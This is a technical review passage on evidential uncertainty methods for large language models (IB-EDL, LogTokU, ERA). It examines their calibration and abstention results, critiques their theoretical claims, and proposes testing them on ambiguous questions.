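Evidential methods for large models start from much less information about the training data. LogTokU, from Ma and colleagues, is one example. *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) presents another prominent one, IB-EDL, and *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a third, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

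| Method | What it takes as evidence | What the experiments measured | Ambiguity tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-EDL | scores for the answer letters | accuracy, calibration, detection of unfamiliar questions | no |
| LogTokU | the highest next-token scores | choosing a second label, detecting wrong answers | no |
| ERA | outputs for four combinations of what the model and the documents contain | answering, abstaining, calibration | no |

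### Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Because the models answer with a letter, Li and colleagues could ignore the rest of the vocabulary, leaving four or five classes per question, and use softplus to turn the scores for the answer letters into evidence.

IB-EDL replaces the 2018 penalty with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the scores carry about the input. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and training draws random scores from these distributions and averages their expected squared error. The new penalty pulls each distribution towards a standard bell curve around zero, so, unlike the 2018 penalty, it discourages large amounts of evidence for right answers as well as wrong ones. The change adds about 2% to the computation.

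The main result was better calibration, meaning the model's confidence came closer to its accuracy. With Llama3-8B, the gap between the two averaged 11.4 percentage points over six datasets after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.6 with the 2018 method and 3.4 with IB-EDL. Accuracy was about the same.

The results for unfamiliar questions are weaker than they first looked. Li and colleagues trained a model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.95 for vacuity on three other sets. McNamara found that their code scored two of these sets as if every question had five options, when nearly all have four. Questions in the third set do have five options, one more than the training questions. On ARC-Easy, also a set of science questions, rerunning the code with four options lowered the AUROC from 0.961 to 0.596.

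That low figure may partly reflect how similar the two sets of science questions are. On university and school mathematics questions, which are less like the training data, IB-EDL reached 0.865 with four options, but the 2018 method reached 0.918. The 2018 method also scored higher in McNamara's own implementation, at 0.898 against 0.723. These are single runs, but they don't suggest that the new penalty improves detection. The rerun did reproduce the calibration results.

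Li and colleagues also trained on data in which they had randomly changed 30% of the labels. They mainly measured accuracy on clean questions, where IB-EDL usually did best. They could have used the noise to test how the model handles ambiguity, because it makes labels less predictable in a known way. They also did not test whether vacuity falls as training data grows, and nothing in this loss or the other single-label losses suggests that it would.

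The idea of evidence as a count also fits multiple choice poorly. McNamara points out that the letter A stands for a different answer in every question. Ten units of evidence for A therefore can't mean ten earlier observations of the same class, as they could for a handwritten 4.

### Reading evidence from an existing model

LogTokU needs no extra training. It takes the K highest scores at each step and uses them directly as the Dirichlet parameters α_k. Expected entropy then measures ambiguity, and a quantity close to vacuity measures missing knowledge:

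K / [(α_1 + 1) + … + (α_K + 1)]

Ma and colleagues suggest that high scores mean the model met many similar cases in training. Several high scores would mean it has learned several good continuations, while uniformly low scores would mean it has learned none. In a medical answer, for example, a comma had high ambiguity and little missing knowledge, because many other words could have come next. The name of an unfamiliar supplement was high on both.

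LogTokU's measure of missing knowledge depends on the overall size of the scores, but ordinary training doesn't determine that size because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of (20, 18) and (30, 28) have the same training loss, but LogTokU's measure is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that training limits the scores anyway. They rewrite the cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms that appear to penalise large scores. This doesn't prove their claim, because the rewritten loss still equals the original. Adding 10 to every score changes the separate terms, but the changes cancel. The scores may still carry useful information for other reasons, such as how the model's weights develop in training, but experiments would have to show this.

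*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) presents a related method that converts the scores of pretrained models into Dirichlet parameters, often by just rescaling them. Its theoretical claims are more cautious, and it describes the method's benefits as largely empirical.

LogTokU did well in two experiments. In the first, a language model labelled the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label, gaining a point if it was correct and losing one if it was wrong. LLaMA2-13B got a normalised score of 86% when it added a label if the missing-knowledge score was low, compared with 75% for the best alternative. But a tweet that expresses two emotions has two valid labels, which is closer to ambiguity than to missing knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that the missing-knowledge score is useful, but not that it measures only missing knowledge.

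The second experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LogTokU detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. Ma and colleagues multiplied the two uncertainties and took the inverse to get one reliability score per token, so a good result can't show that either uncertainty measures what it should.

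*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to commercial models whose scores are hidden. It trains a second model to imitate the first and reads the evidence from the second model's scores. Even if the second model reproduces the answers well, its scores may not reflect how much training data the first model had.

### Deciding when to say "I don't know"

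ERA is for systems that search for relevant documents before answering. Its four classes are defined by whether the model can answer the question unaided and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If neither is true, the system should abstain.

Shin and colleagues labelled a training question as known if the model answered it correctly in all ten attempts without documents, and they used GPT-4o to judge whether the passages contained the answer. They then trained two small output layers to predict the situation, one from the question alone and the other from the question and the passages. Both layers used the expected cross-entropy with the 2018 penalty as their loss.

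The beliefs from the two layers also give a conflict score. Let s_1 and n_1 be the first layer's belief that the passages do or don't support an answer, and s_2 and n_2 the second layer's. The conflict is

s_1 × n_2 + n_1 × s_2

If the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2 from the question alone and 0.1 and 0.8 with the passages included, the conflict is 0.50. When ERA trains the model to prefer good responses over bad ones, it gives such examples more weight, provided the second layer has low vacuity.

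Shin and colleagues interpret this as conflict between the model's own knowledge and the documents. That seems doubtful, because the first layer has no access to the passages and can only predict whether they contain the answer. A high score may just mean that this prediction was wrong.

The system as a whole did outperform earlier methods. On three sets of questions, its combined score for answering and abstaining was 0.60 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.52 for the best earlier method, and 0.55 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.47. Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the scores and made the model more overconfident.

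In ERA, lacking an answer is one of four situations that the network learns to recognize from labels, much as Wang's network learned from counts. Vacuity only shows how unsure the network is about which situation applies. The related method *EvidentialRAG* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by treating the retrieved passages as observations, so vacuity is high when they provide little evidence.

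Shin and colleagues say that ERA separates ambiguity from missing knowledge, but they had no set of questions with known ambiguity to test it on. AmbigQA is one such set, in which people have marked the questions that have more than one reading. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used it and found that common uncertainty scores for language models didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, even in combination, and that adding a separate prediction of ambiguity made it easier to tell which answers were wrong. Researchers could test an evidential method on AmbigQA too. If a model can answer every reading of an ambiguous question, rewriting the question to allow only one reading should lower the ambiguity score and leave the missing-knowledge score about the same.
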